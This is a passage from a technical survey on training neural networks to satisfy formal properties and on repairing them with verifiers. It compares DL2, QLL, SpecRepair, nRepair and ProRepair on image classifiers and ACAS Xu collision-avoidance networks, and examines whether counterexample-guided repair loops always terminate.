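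- Similarity: for inputs near a picture of a car, "truck" must score higher than "dog" by a set margin. (The full rule contains further conditions of this kind.)
- Segment: for a blend of two images, the output must be close to the same blend of their two outputs.

| Rule | Data | Rule satisfied in tests, without → with DL2 | Accuracy, without → with DL2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | MNIST | 0% → 99.96% | 99.56% → 99.60% |
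| Robustness | Fashion-MNIST | 0% → 99.91% | 92.56% → 92.93% |
| Robustness | CIFAR-10 | 0% → 99.95% | 92.18% → 92.18% |
| Lipschitz | MNIST | 0% → 100% | 99.62% → 99.56% |
| Lipschitz | Fashion-MNIST | 0% → 98.64% | 92.79% → 81.10% |
| Lipschitz | CIFAR-10 | 0% → 99.55% | 92.11% → 92.05% |
| Similarity | CIFAR-10 | 50.47% → 99.42% | 91.89% → 88.99% |
| Segment | MNIST | 17.58% → 42.19% | 98.27% → 97.60% |
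| Segment | Fashion-MNIST | 21.24% → 53.16% | 88.58% → 87.77% |

Most rules went from failing on every test to failing on almost none, though the segment rule still failed on about half after training. Accuracy usually fell only slightly, except with the Lipschitz rule on Fashion-MNIST, which lowered it by more than 11 points. The search made each pass through the data take roughly ten times as long, whereas rules that referred only to training images roughly doubled the time.

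Rules could also replace missing labels. On CIFAR-100, Fischer and colleagues used labels for only 20 per cent of the training images. For the rest, they required that the total probability of each group of related classes, such as "people", be close to zero or close to one. This rule raised accuracy from 45.20 to 47.40 per cent. In another test, a network learned to predict shortest distances in a graph without any correct answers to train on, using only a logical description of what such distances must satisfy. Its mean squared error was 0.103, against 0.0895 for a network trained on the correct answers.

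Fischer and colleagues didn't run a verifier on these networks, so the share of rules that could have been proved is unknown.

### From images to controllers

Rules for a controller, such as the ACAS Xu properties, usually give a range for each sensor reading rather than a small neighbourhood around a training example. Flinkow and colleagues adapted the PGD search to such ranges in their 2025 framework and tried it on a simulated gliding drone modelled on the winged seeds of the Javan cucumber. A small network receives six measurements and shifts the drone's centre of mass so that it descends in a straight line.

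One rule required the drone to pitch down whenever it was far above the line. Before property-driven training, the network obeyed this rule on 96.88 per cent of random samples but on only 34.38 per cent of those found by PGD. Training with DL2 raised these figures to 100 and 98.44 per cent. A rule that limited how sharply the output may change was harder to satisfy. Compliance on PGD samples rose from 0 to only 71.88 per cent, and the typical prediction error rose from about 3 to 15 per cent of the controller's output range. These figures also come from tests, and Flinkow and colleagues write that loss-based methods give "(almost) no formal guarantees".

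Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024), in *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, did try to prove that a trained network satisfied its rule. They photographed a Lego road from a small robot car and trained a network of about 234,000 weights to find the centre of the track in each picture. The rule was that small pixel changes should move the predicted point only slightly. Training with a differentiable logic made the network satisfy the rule much more often in tests, but no verifier proved it. Two verifiers did not support the network's operations, one stopped with an error, and one returned "unknown".

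Another tool did compute bounds for one image, with each pixel allowed to change by 0.001. It placed the horizontal position of the track between pixels 8 and 107 in a picture 112 pixels wide, compared with 9 to 107 for the network trained without the rule. So the extra training had not made the network easier to bound. The rule may still hold, since the network contained max-pooling layers (which keep the largest value in each small patch) and a tanh function. Many verifiers handle these poorly or not at all, so anyone who wants a proof has to choose a network that the verifier can handle.

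### One specification for training and proof

Even with a suitable network, the training program and the verifier may use different rules. Cordeiro and colleagues report that researchers have found such mismatches even for simple robustness properties. The training program needs the rule as a loss function, while verifiers read a low-level language called VNN-LIB, in which a robustness rule that takes one line of mathematics can fill a couple of thousand lines. Vehicle, a specification language, addresses this by compiling a single specification into both a loss function and VNN-LIB.

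The translation into a loss can itself contain mistakes. Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, rebuilt DL2 and several other logics in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and found and corrected errors in the published literature. They also discuss a theorem that no smooth operation on numbers can represent "and" with all three of these desirable properties: the value improves whenever either part improves, "A and A" has the same value as "A", and the grouping of terms makes no difference. DL2's addition, for example, lacks the second property because it counts a repeated condition twice.

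Using the same specification for training and verification ensures that the network is trained on the rule the verifier will check. It does not determine how close training comes to producing a provable network, and measuring that took an experiment that included both training and verification.

### How much a verifier could prove

Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, trained small image classifiers with DL2, four fuzzy logics (which express truth as a number from 0 to 1), STL (a logic from control engineering), and their own Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL). They then checked each rule on neighbourhoods of test images with random samples, with a PGD search, and with the verifier Marabou, limited to 30 seconds per case. They ran the PGD search twice, once guided by the training loss and once by the QLL loss.

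The table gives averages over five training runs. The first rule requires the correct digit to score at least 0.7, and the second requires it to score highest. The third requires a piece of clothing to score higher as its own class than as any kind of footwear, and the reverse for footwear. The last requires the network to report exactly one of each pair of opposite faces as visible in photographs of dice.

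| Rule | Training | Accuracy | Random samples | Own search | QLL search | Proved | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit above 0.7 | ordinary | 97.6% | 99.9% | – | 19.3% | 2.0% | 14.2% |
| Digit above 0.7 | DL2 | 97.6% | 100% | 100% | 62.7% | 24.2% | 29.2% |
| Digit above 0.7 | QLL | 97.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93.4% | 6.6% |
| Digit highest | ordinary | 97.6% | 94.0% | – | 0% | 0% | 0% |
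| Digit highest | DL2 | 97.1% | 84.5% | 70.4% | 23.1% | 10.4% | 26.4% |
| Digit highest | Gödel fuzzy logic | 97.5% | 95.3% | 94.7% | 0.3% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Digit highest | QLL | 96.1% | 95.9% | 67.7% | 67.8% | 46.0% | 30.0% |
| Clothing or footwear | ordinary | 87.4% | 99.9% | – | 35.8% | 19.0% | 1.8% |
| Clothing or footwear | DL2 | 86.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 61.8% | 31.0% | 36.6% |
| Clothing or footwear | QLL | 85.2% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 87.2% | 12.0% |
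| Opposite dice faces | ordinary | 83.8% | 90.6% | – | 25.6% | 6.2% | 5.6% |
| Opposite dice faces | DL2 | 83.7% | 93.8% | 90.0% | 34.1% | 3.2% | 6.5% |
| Opposite dice faces | QLL | 82.5% | 95.9% | 51.5% | 49.7% | 14.7% | 5.9% |

With DL2 on the first rule, the network's own search found no violations. The QLL search found violations for 37 per cent of the images, and Marabou found counterexamples in 46.6 per cent of the cases it checked. With the Gödel logic, its own search found no violation in nearly 95 per cent of cases, but Marabou found a counterexample in practically every one.

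A search of this kind has no direction to follow where its loss is flat. The search in the 2026 set-up works by increasing the rule's own loss, but DL2's loss is zero wherever the rule holds, as in the toy example above. Fischer and colleagues avoided this flat area by minimising the loss of the negated rule, so the figures may understate what their original procedure would achieve.

The first rule gives the clearest comparison because it contains no "and" or "or". QLL and STL use the difference between 0.7 and the score, which becomes negative once the rule holds, while DL2 cuts the difference off at zero. That change alone raised the proved share from 24.2 per cent with DL2 to 93.4 per cent with both QLL and STL. The uncut loss still gives the search a gradient to follow where the rule holds. It also trains the network to satisfy the rule by a wider margin, which makes a proof easier. But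 the rule is weak because it does not stop a wrong digit from scoring higher still, so a network could satisfy it by raising all its scores.

For "and", QLL uses a smooth version of the maximum, (1/p) log(eᵖᵃ + eᵖᵇ), which gets closer to the true maximum as p increases. With losses of 3.75 and 1.25 and p = 1, the result is about 3.83, and 92 per cent of the gradient goes to the larger violation. The table uses p = 5. With p = 1, the proved share for clothing and footwear reached 97.4 per cent, with an accuracy of 84.4 per cent.

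For the rule that the correct digit must score highest, QLL's formula with p = 1 is exactly the standard cross-entropy loss for training classifiers. With p = 5, it is the same loss on rescaled scores. QLL therefore amounts to a familiar form of adversarial training on this rule, and much of its lead over DL2 may come from a well-tried loss rather than new logic. The size of the lead is also uncertain because the proved share varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 23.2 points for QLL and 21.6 for DL2.

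Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026), in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, develop the theory behind QLL. They object that DL2's theorem about a loss of exactly zero is of little use because the loss never reaches zero in practice. They also claim, citing the experiments, that none of the popular logics turned a low loss into good verification results. That goes too far, because STL matched QLL on the first rule and came close on a simpler dice rule, with 82.4 per cent proved against QLL's 82.9. Their own theorem links the value of the loss to a degree of satisfaction only for formulas without "for every input", so it does not show that a rule satisfied at a sampled point holds throughout a region.

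Flinkow and colleagues likewise give no proven bound that would let a developer infer the share of cases proved from the loss. The measured relation between the two varies from one experiment to another. When the allowed pixel changes were half as large as in training, Marabou proved the first rule in 95.6 per cent of cases after DL2 training, against 66.6 per cent after ordinary training. On the dice rule in the table, DL2 did not raise the proved share, although its own search found no counterexample in 90 per cent of cases.

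Training all the networks in the experiment took about three days and 17 hours, and verification took almost nine days. Verification took this long even though the networks had only two small convolutional layers (layers that apply the same few weights across the whole image) and the verifier checked only a sample of the test images.

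## Aircraft collision avoidance: repair by counterexamples

A year after Lin and colleagues reported that counterexample training had mostly failed on the ACAS Xu networks, Bauer-Marquart, Boetius, Leue and Schilling presented a counterexample-guided repair loop that worked much better. In *SpecRepair*, they report that it repaired 28 of 36 cases on the same family of networks, each with a proof that the repaired network met its specification. The repaired networks typically agreed with the originals on 99.5 per cent of test points.

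### How SpecRepair works

The tool, also called SpecRepair, starts from a network that breaks its specification and from the network's training data. For ACAS Xu, Bauer-Marquart and colleagues replaced the unpublished data with sampled points, as Lin and colleagues had done. The repair then runs in a loop:

1. Search the input set of each property for the point with the largest violation.
2. Retrain the network on its ordinary loss plus a penalty for each counterexample. The penalty is the violation at that point multiplied by a weight, which starts at 1.
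3. If the network still gets a counterexample wrong, double that counterexample's weight and retrain.
4. Once the network handles all the counterexamples correctly, search again. Any new one leads back to step 2.
5. If the search finds nothing, run a verifier. A proof ends the repair, and a counterexample from the verifier leads back to step 2.

The search is much faster than the verifier, and most repairs need the verifier only once. These steps don't guarantee that the loop ends, so each run had a three-hour limit.

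Step 3 doubles the penalty weight to handle conflicts between the ordinary loss and the rule. Suppose a network has a single weight w and an ordinary loss of (w − 1)², and its violation at some counterexample equals w when w is positive. With a penalty weight of 1, the total loss is lowest at w = 0.5, so training settles there and the violation remains. With a penalty weight of 2, the minimum moves to w = 0 and the violation disappears. A method with a fixed penalty weight needs a suitable value from the start.

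Step 1 looks for the worst point because a loop can list only a few of the counterexamples. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) describes a way to count them and applies it to property 2, the rule about when "clear of conflict" may be the worst-rated advisory. On one of the 34 networks that break this rule, at least 2.35 per cent of the region consists of counterexamples. On a grid with three decimal places, that is at least 23,547 points. A verifier returns one of them, and correcting it helps only if the correction carries over to the others.

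In the toy warning system, the choice of which point to penalise can matter a lot. Suppose training changes only the four output weights, ignores the ordinary loss, and stops as soon as the penalised point obeys the rule. Penalising the counterexample at v = 4, θ = 1 reduces the gap there from 3.75 to zero, but the gap at the worst point, (5, 0.5), is still about 1.6. The network still breaks the rule in 11 per cent of the region, down from 55 per cent. Penalising the worst point instead changes the weights to 1.35 and −0.7 for "Report" and to 0.15 and 0.7 for "Ignore". The gap becomes 1.4q2 − 1.2q1, which is never positive in the region, so this single counterexample repairs the network.

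That repair doesn't make the proof easy. Interval arithmetic still gives an upper bound of 6.9 on the gap in the repaired toy network, although the true maximum is zero. Training on points does not directly tighten the certified bounds, so the remaining tightening has to come from the verifier.

In larger networks, a correction at one point can create a violation elsewhere, so SpecRepair searches again after each repair. To choose a search method, Bauer-Marquart and colleagues compared three general-purpose optimisers on property 2 across all 45 networks. Differential evolution was the fastest, but they chose SHGO, a global optimiser, because it found more severe violations. In their experiments, using the most severe violation found led to more successful repairs than stopping at the first counterexample.

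### Results on the ACAS Xu networks

The experiment compared SpecRepair with three other tools. For all four, the verifier ERAN checked the finished networks.

| Tool | Repaired and proved | Median accuracy | Median score error | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecRepair | 28 of 36 | 99.5% | 0.1 | 573 s |
| nRepair | 29 of 36 | 87.6% | 1,996.1 | 10 s |
| DL2 | 3 of 36 | 93.4% | 6.03 | 10,841 s |
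| Minimal modification | 0 of 35 | – | – | 10,832 s |

Accuracy again means agreement with the original network, and the score error is the average difference between the old and new scores. Both measures cover only successful repairs. The paper gives the number of cases as 34, 35 and 36 in different places. The figures here follow its tables, where the outcomes add up to 36 for every tool except minimal modification.

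Minimal modification searches for the smallest weight change that makes the network satisfy the rule. It uses the verifier Marabou for this search, which exceeded the three-hour limit in every case.

nRepair is the method from *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly*. A verifier supplies counterexamples, and the tool sends inputs that violate the rule to a copy of the network with adjusted weights. It repaired one case more than SpecRepair and was far quicker, but its networks gave a different advisory on about one test point in eight. Its very large score errors arise because it tries to preserve only the top advisory and lets the scores drift.

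nRepair's own paper gives a more favourable account, with a success rate of 98.46 per cent on ACAS Xu, 6.5 minutes per network, and 97.51 per cent agreement with the original networks across all its experiments. Those experiments comprised 587 repair tasks on 41 networks, including image classifiers, so the two papers did not count the same things. The lower accuracy comes from the developers of a competing tool, but it is the only one of the two measured on the same cases as SpecRepair's.

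SpecRepair and nRepair failed on different networks. Of the 33 cases for property 2, both tools repaired 24, SpecRepair alone repaired four and nRepair alone repaired five. A repair was therefore possible in every case, including the five where SpecRepair failed.

SpecRepair spent most of its time on verification. The paper's appendix gives median times of 265 seconds for verification, 13 for retraining and 6.5 for the search. The median total there is 300 seconds, while the main table gives 573, and the paper does not explain the difference. DL2's time is the sum of five runs with different weights for the rule.

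### Results on images

Bauer-Marquart and colleagues also repaired two image classifiers. Each repair dealt with a single image and required the correct class to score highest for any change of up to 0.03 to each pixel.

| Data | Tool | Repaired and proved | Median accuracy | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | SpecRepair | 100 of 100 | 96.0% | 164 s |
| MNIST | nRepair | 84 of 100 | 97.3% | 36 s |
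| MNIST | DL2 | 10 of 100 | 91.9% | 18,839 s |
| CIFAR-10 | SpecRepair | 88 of 100 | 69.6% | 4,270 s |
| CIFAR-10 | DL2 | 100 of 100 | 61.8% | 26,724 s |

The MNIST network started at 97.8 per cent accuracy, so making it robust around one image typically lowered accuracy by almost two points. In the worst case, accuracy fell to 69.3 per cent. Repairing ten images together succeeded in all ten attempts, with a median accuracy of 93.1 per cent. Repairing 25 together succeeded in three of four attempts, with a median of 93.5 per cent. nRepair failed on all of these groups.

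This network was trained with DiffAI, a form of abstraction-guided training, before the counterexample repair began. That may be why its proofs took a median of only 0.8 seconds. Because the experiment combines the two approaches, its 100% success rate does not show that counterexample repair would work as well alone.

The CIFAR-10 network started at only 58.6 per cent accuracy, and both tools improved it, presumably because the repair continued training that had stopped early. The CIFAR-10 results therefore do not show how much accuracy is lost through repair. SpecRepair kept or gained more accuracy than DL2 but left 12 cases without a proof.

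### Why this loop succeeded where the earlier one failed

Lin and colleagues attempted a harder task, since they required each network to satisfy every property that applies to it. Of SpecRepair's 36 cases, 33 concern property 2 alone, including all 28 successes. Property 2 can be repaired without changing any advisory.

SpecRepair repaired none of the three remaining cases. For property 7, ERAN returned "unknown". This property forbids strong turns when vertical separation is large, and it covers almost every distance, angle and speed that the network accepts. SpecRepair ran out of time on the other two cases, which were property 8 and a combination of properties 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8 for the same network. The combination is the closest to ART's task, and ART did produce a proof for that network.

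The difference in scope does not explain everything, because DL2 also trains on counterexamples and failed on property 2 in all but three cases. DL2 keeps the weight of the rule fixed during training, so Bauer-Marquart and colleagues tried five values between 0.01 and 0.5 and counted the best result. They attribute the failures to DL2's built-in cross-entropy loss, which rewards the right advisory without preserving the scores, and to its having no stopping rule other than a large number of iterations. But a version with a different loss repaired nothing, so the loss is unlikely to be the main cause. The fixed weight is a plausible one. Lin and colleagues also do not describe increasing the weight of counterexamples that remain.

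Searching for the worst counterexample probably matters less. When Boetius and colleagues varied the search in a later version of the method, even the least successful variant repaired 28 of 34 property 2 cases. ReluVal, which supplied the counterexamples in Lin and colleagues' experiment, does not look for the worst one, but this difference alone is unlikely to explain why their repairs mostly failed while those of Boetius and colleagues mostly succeeded.

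The retraining also differed in ways that affect accuracy. Boetius and colleagues trained the networks against the five original scores for each point, with a learning rate of 0.0001. Lin and colleagues trained on only the top advisory and report a learning rate for ART that is ten times higher. Training on all five scores keeps a network closer to its old behaviour than training on a single label, and smaller steps change it less. These differences, rather than the choice between counterexamples and bounds, may therefore explain some of the accuracy lost in the ART experiments.

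The accuracies need some care to compare because the two papers drew different test points, and ART's 96.1 per cent is a mean while SpecRepair's 99.5 per cent is a median. The difference between mean and median matters here because the SpecRepair table lists an accuracy of only 14.5 per cent for one repaired network. The mean over all 28 repaired networks is 96.3 per cent, almost the same as ART's, but it rises to 99.3 per cent if that network is left out.

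The 14.5 per cent is probably a mistake. The score error in the same row is 0.15, well within the range of the other networks, which all agree with their originals on at least 98.1 per cent of points. Boetius and colleagues' later experiment also supports the higher figure. They measured accuracy on a grid of more than 24 million points per network, excluding the counterexamples, and again found a median of about 99.5 per cent. Excluding them is very unlikely to have inflated the median, because a repair for property 2 need not change any advisory.

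Lin and colleagues' pessimism about counterexamples was therefore too broad. When a network breaks a single rule in a limited part of its input space, a counterexample loop with growing penalties usually ends with a proof that the network obeys the rule, and it preserves the network's behaviour at least as well as ART does. ART has the better record on a network's full set of rules, because SpecRepair's only attempt at a combination of rules failed.

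SpecRepair's proofs also cover only the property under repair. Retraining could have broken another property that held before, and the paper does not report checking for this. Such a check would now take little time, because the best verifiers that Ladner and colleagues tested in 2026 solve every ACAS Xu problem quickly. These verifiers could probably also decide the two cases that ERAN left "unknown" under its default time limit.

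### Repair with certified bounds over regions

Other tools compute a correction to the weights instead of searching for one by retraining. They use the fact that in a region where no neuron switches between active and inactive, a ReLU network's outputs depend linearly on the input and, separately, on the weights of any one layer. Finding a small weight change that satisfies the rule at every corner of the region is then a linear program, which standard solvers can handle. If the rule consists of linear inequalities and holds at the corners, it holds throughout the region, because the network is linear there.

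The drawback is that the number of corners doubles with each added input. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) tested such repairs on HCAS, a simplified collision-avoidance network with three inputs, because the rival tool PRDNN could not handle the five inputs of ACAS Xu. Both PRDNN and the paper's own tool repaired all the faulty regions in HCAS. APRNN, a successor from 2023, can repair five-dimensional regions, but repairing a 16-dimensional region, which has 65,536 corners, takes it more than 10,000 seconds and 200 gigabytes of memory.

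*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the corners by combining counterexamples with certified bounds. Its tool, ProRepair, first uses linear expressions in the inputs to bound how far each region's outputs can break the rule. It then finds the point where such an expression gives the worst violation, which is easy to compute, and adds that point to its list of counterexamples if the real network breaks the rule there.

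ProRepair corrects a counterexample without changing the network's last layers. It starts from the values that reach those layers and searches nearby for a small box of values that provably lead to an allowed output. It then trains the earlier layers until the counterexample's values fall inside the box. After each round of corrections, ProRepair recomputes the bounds and splits in half every region it still cannot verify. It chooses which input to split along in much the same way as ART.

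Ma and colleagues tested ProRepair on property 2 of ACAS Xu. It repaired all 36 networks they tried, in 4.4 seconds on average, while APRNN repaired eight of them, in 20 to 26 seconds each. APRNN started from more than 500 subregions cut by hand, while ProRepair ended with an average of 150. A variant of ProRepair that always cut a region along its widest input repaired only 34 networks, needed 358 subregions and took 7.5 seconds. To finish hard cases, ProRepair also called a complete verifier, which can settle any property given enough time, whenever the number of subregions doubled.

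The tightness of the bounds made a large difference in a related test on images, where each task was to make a classifier robust to changes in a certain number of input values. The table shows how many of 50 tasks succeeded with plain intervals (IBP) and with ProRepair's usual linear bounds:

| Input values allowed to change | 20 | 60 | 100 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | 49 | 39 | 11 | 0 |
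| Linear bounds | 50 | 49 | 48 | 41 |

Ma and colleagues report no accuracy for the repaired ACAS Xu networks, so their success rate can't show whether the networks are still useful. They also state property 2 more strictly than Katz and colleagues did. Their version requires "clear of conflict" to have the lowest score, where the original only requires that it not have the highest, so the network must give this advisory throughout the region. Meeting the stricter property changes the advisory wherever the original network would have recommended a turn, and a network that always reports "clear of conflict" would satisfy it. If the experiment enforced the property as written, its 36 successes are not directly comparable with SpecRepair's 28.

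The same question arises for ART. The introduction to Lin and colleagues' paper paraphrases property 2 in the stricter form, but the experiment uses properties from the published set, so it probably enforced the original form. If it enforced the stricter form, that would account for some of the lost accuracy.

Later retraining can undo any of these guarantees. Pham and Sun (2024), in *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*, address this by storing part of each proof, namely a lower and an upper limit for every neuron. When the network later learns from new data, a penalty discourages weight changes that would break these limits. If some limits break anyway, the method relaxes them where the proof still works and otherwise adjusts the weights. In one example, they retrain an ACAS Xu network on inputs from property 10's region while preserving property 3. Their method preserved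 all the proved properties in tests on ACAS Xu, two image data sets and census data, whereas ordinary methods for continued training often lost some. The method might also protect a network's other properties during SpecRepair, but Pham and Sun did not test it on repair because they start from networks that already satisfy the properties to be preserved.

Another approach leaves the network's errors in place and overrules them. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, trained networks to reproduce the lookup tables of two simplified collision-avoidance systems, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. They then checked each network against every entry of its table and stored the entries it got wrong. The combined system looks in this smaller table first and uses the network only for inputs that are not in it. The best networks reproduced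 at least 97 per cent of the entries, and the combined system needed almost a thousand times less storage than the full table for turns and more than ten times less for climbs and descents. It gives the original advisory at every grid point, which is a stricter requirement than the ten ACAS Xu properties, but the guarantee does not extend to inputs between grid points. An earlier safety net did cover whole regions, by storing every box of inputs on which verifiers could not confirm the network's advisories. That study had 304,000 boxes to check, even though it fixed both aircraft's speeds and considered only encounters with no time left before the loss of vertical separation.

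## Does removing counterexamples ever end?

SpecRepair's design does not guarantee that its loop ends. Boetius and colleagues proved that loops of this kind end for some simple models, constructed examples in which they run forever, and left open the case that matters most in practice.

### Repair as an optimisation problem

Let θ stand for a network's adjustable weights and J(θ) for its ordinary loss. Let g(θ, x) be the margin by which the output at input x satisfies the property. The margin is negative at a counterexample and zero or positive everywhere else. Repairing the network then means solving

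**minimise J(θ) subject to g(θ, x) ≥ 0 for every x in X.**

This is a robust optimisation problem, also called a semi-infinite program. It has one constraint for each input and therefore infinitely many. The counterexample loop replaces them with a finite list that grows by one each round:

1. Minimise J(θ) subject to g(θ, x) ≥ 0 for the counterexamples x₁, …, x_N found so far.
2. Find the input in X with the smallest margin. Stop if that margin is not negative.
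3. Otherwise, add this input to the list and return to step 1.

Step 1 ignores most of the constraints, so the loss it reaches is never higher than that of the best possible repair. If the loop stops, the final network satisfies all the constraints, so it is a best repair. This argument requires step 1 to find a true minimum, but gradient descent usually finds only an approximate one.

### Models for which the loop always ends

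For a linear regression model with a linear property, the margin is linear in x. A linear function on a box takes its smallest value at a corner, so the worst counterexample is always a corner. A box with d inputs has 2ᵈ corners, so step 2 eventually returns one that is already on the list. Step 1 has already made the margin there nonnegative, so the loop stops. The proof works for any loss J and any bounded input set with flat sides.

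A single ReLU neuron is nonlinear, but its output is monotonic in each input when the others are fixed. From any worst point, we can therefore move each input in turn to one end of its range, without increasing the margin, until we reach a corner. That corner is as bad as the starting point, so the same proof applies if the search chooses corners whenever there is a tie. The proof also covers linear classifiers.

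For linear regression, the result makes the loop unnecessary, because a solver can take all the corners as constraints from the start. Boetius and colleagues tried this on learned indexes, which use small models to predict the position of a key in a sorted database. Each model has one input, so each property has only two corners. The solver repaired 72 of 100 models, guaranteeing predictions within 100 positions of the right answer, compared with 58 for SpecRepair and 30 for Ouroboros, an older counterexample loop. The solver finds a repair whenever one exists, so SpecRepair missed 14 possible repairs. However, Boetius and colleagues allowed SpecRepair only two rounds.

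The proof does not apply to networks with hidden layers. Their worst input can lie anywhere inside the box, and it can move whenever the weights change.

### An endless loop with unbounded inputs

Boetius and colleagues' first endless example has a single weight θ and the margin

**g(θ, x) = ReLU(θ − x) + ReLU(−θ) − 1,**

which must not be negative for any real number x. The loss is ReLU(−θ), so it is zero whenever θ is zero or positive. The best repair is θ = −1, because the second term then equals 1 whatever x is.

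Suppose the loop starts at θ = 0. Every x from 0 upwards has a margin of −1, so the verifier may return x = 0. The lowest-loss correction is to raise θ to 1, which keeps the loss at zero. Now x = 1 is a worst counterexample, so θ rises to 2, then 3, and so on, moving further from the solution in every round.

This requires step 1 to find the lowest loss each time. From the first correction onwards, θ = −1 is a local minimum, and the loop would end if retraining settled there. The example also needs unbounded inputs. If x could not exceed 10, θ would reach 11 after eleven counterexamples and the property would hold. Boetius and colleagues also give a fully connected network with the same behaviour, but only one of its weights may change.

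### Counterexamples that are not the worst

Most verifiers stop at the first counterexample they find. Boetius and colleagues call these verifiers "early-exit" and those that return the worst counterexample "optimal". With an early-exit verifier, the loop can run forever even on a linear regression model with bounded inputs.

Their example is a model with output θ − x, which must not be negative for any x between 0 and 1. The loss is |θ|, so the best repair is θ = 1. An optimal verifier returns x = 1, and one correction completes the repair. Suppose instead that the verifier returns x = 1/2 − 1/(N + 2) in round N. Each of these inputs is a genuine counterexample, and the cheapest correction is to set θ equal to it:

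| Round | Counterexample and new θ | Violation corrected | Worst violation remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.833 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 0.300 | 0.050 | 0.700 |
| 4 | 0.333 | 0.033 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 0.417 | 0.008 | 0.583 |
| 100 | 0.490 | 0.0001 | 0.510 |

The weight approaches 0.5 and never passes it, so the worst violation stays above 0.5. The corrections shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to only half the required change.

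A verifier can avoid this without finding the worst point. In *Convex semi-infinite programming algorithms with inexact separation oracles*, Oustry and Cerulli (2023) analysed searches that always find at least a fixed share, 1 − δ, of the worst violation. They prove that if the loss is strongly convex and the constraints are linear in the weights, the loss approaches that of the best repair. Their bound on the remaining gap after k rounds is proportional to 1/((1 − δ)²(k + 2)), so counterexamples half as bad as the worst make the bound four times as large, but the loop still converges. In the table, by contrast, the tenth counterexample has only 1.3 per cent of the worst violation, and the share keeps falling towards zero.

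The worst counterexample is not always the most useful one. *Optimality-Based Discretization Methods for the Global Optimization of Nonconvex Semi-Infinite Programs* (Turan, Jäschke and Kannan, 2023) describes a test problem in which the loop needs 27 worst-violation points to reach the optimum, although one well-chosen point would have been enough. *Are There Good Mistakes?* (Jha and Seshia, 2014) studies program synthesis, where the same kind of loop searches for a correct program, and proves that using minimal counterexamples does not let the loop solve any additional class of problems.

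### Ordinary networks with bounded input sets

Boetius and colleagues could not determine whether the loop always ends for an ordinary network with a bounded input set when all its weights may change and the verifier returns the worst counterexample. This case includes the ACAS Xu properties and the robustness of image classifiers. The corner argument fails here. Their unbounded example doesn't apply either, because counterexamples in a bounded set cannot grow without limit.

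But a loop can also go on forever while its counterexamples converge. Consider a network with the output |x − θ| + θ − 0.5, which must not be negative for any x between 0 and 1. A ReLU network with two hidden layers can compute this for any θ from zero upwards, with θ as one of its biases, since |x − θ| = ReLU(x − θ) + ReLU(θ − x). Let the loss again be |θ|. The worst input is always x = θ, where the output is θ − 0.5, so the property requires θ to be at least 0.5. Starting from θ = 0, the loop proceeds as follows:

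- The worst input is 0, with a violation of 0.5. Correcting it requires 2θ − 0.5 ≥ 0, so θ becomes 0.25.
- The worst input is now 0.25, with a violation of 0.25, and θ becomes 0.375.
- The worst input is now 0.375, with a violation of 0.125, and θ becomes 0.4375.

Each round halves the violation without removing it. So if only one weight may change, the process may never end, even when inputs are bounded and each round uses the worst counterexample. The example doesn't show whether the process always ends when all weights may change. In this network, raising the output bias by 0.5 would fix the violation immediately.

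The behaviour agrees with known results in optimisation, where the same loop is called the Blankenship–Falk algorithm. *Computing T-optimal designs via nested semi-infinite programming and twofold adaptive discretization* (2022) gives the standard theorem. If the set of solutions allowed at the start is closed and bounded, the loop either stops at an optimum or produces a sequence whose limit points are all optimal. Turan and colleagues note that the loop may not reach a point that satisfies every constraint within a finite number of rounds.

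Later proofs that a loop ends rely on additional assumptions. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) proves this for a different repair method, which works backwards through boxes of states over a limited number of time steps, provided that the number of options at each step is finite. *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis* (Hsieh, Waga and Suenaga, 2025) proves it for a search for Lyapunov functions, which are energy-like functions that show a system settles down. Each counterexample rules out part of the set of possible parameters, and the search always tries the centre of what remains. The set therefore keeps shrinking until the loop finds a solution or shows that at most a very small set of solutions is left.

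The same idea fixes the example with output θ − x. If θ may lie between 0 and 1.5, the loop first tries the midpoint, 0.75. Any counterexample then rules out all values up to 0.75, so the next midpoint is at least 1.125, which satisfies the property. However, the loop no longer minimizes the loss. The proof also requires the set of suitable parameters to be convex, which is generally not true of a neural network's weights.

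On a computer, each weight can take only finitely many values. A loop that solved step 1 exactly would therefore eventually end, because each counterexample rules out at least the current weights. But an ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights, so the number of possible settings is far too large for this guarantee to be useful.

### What happened in the experiments

Boetius and colleagues then compared the two kinds of verifier on actual repairs. They modified ERAN so that the same program could either stop at the first counterexample or continue to the worst, and they used SpecRepair's retraining in both cases. The comparison covered four sets of networks:

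- 34 ACAS Xu networks that break property 2
- 50 repairs of an MNIST network, each for robustness around 25 images
- 100 repairs of a small CollisionDetection network, each for robustness around ten inputs
- 50 small networks from learned indexes, which choose the regression model that will look up a key

Including the 100 regression models described earlier, there are 150 learned-index cases. The percentages below come from Boetius and colleagues' talk on the results. They counted running times within 30 seconds of each other as equal. The remaining cases in each row are ties or failed repairs.

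| Data | Early-exit took less time | Optimal took less time | Early-exit needed fewer rounds | Optimal needed fewer rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 97% | 0% | 18% | 79% |
| MNIST | 86% | 6% | 20% | 56% |
| CollisionDetection | 10% | 9% | 28% | 56% |
| Learned-index networks | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

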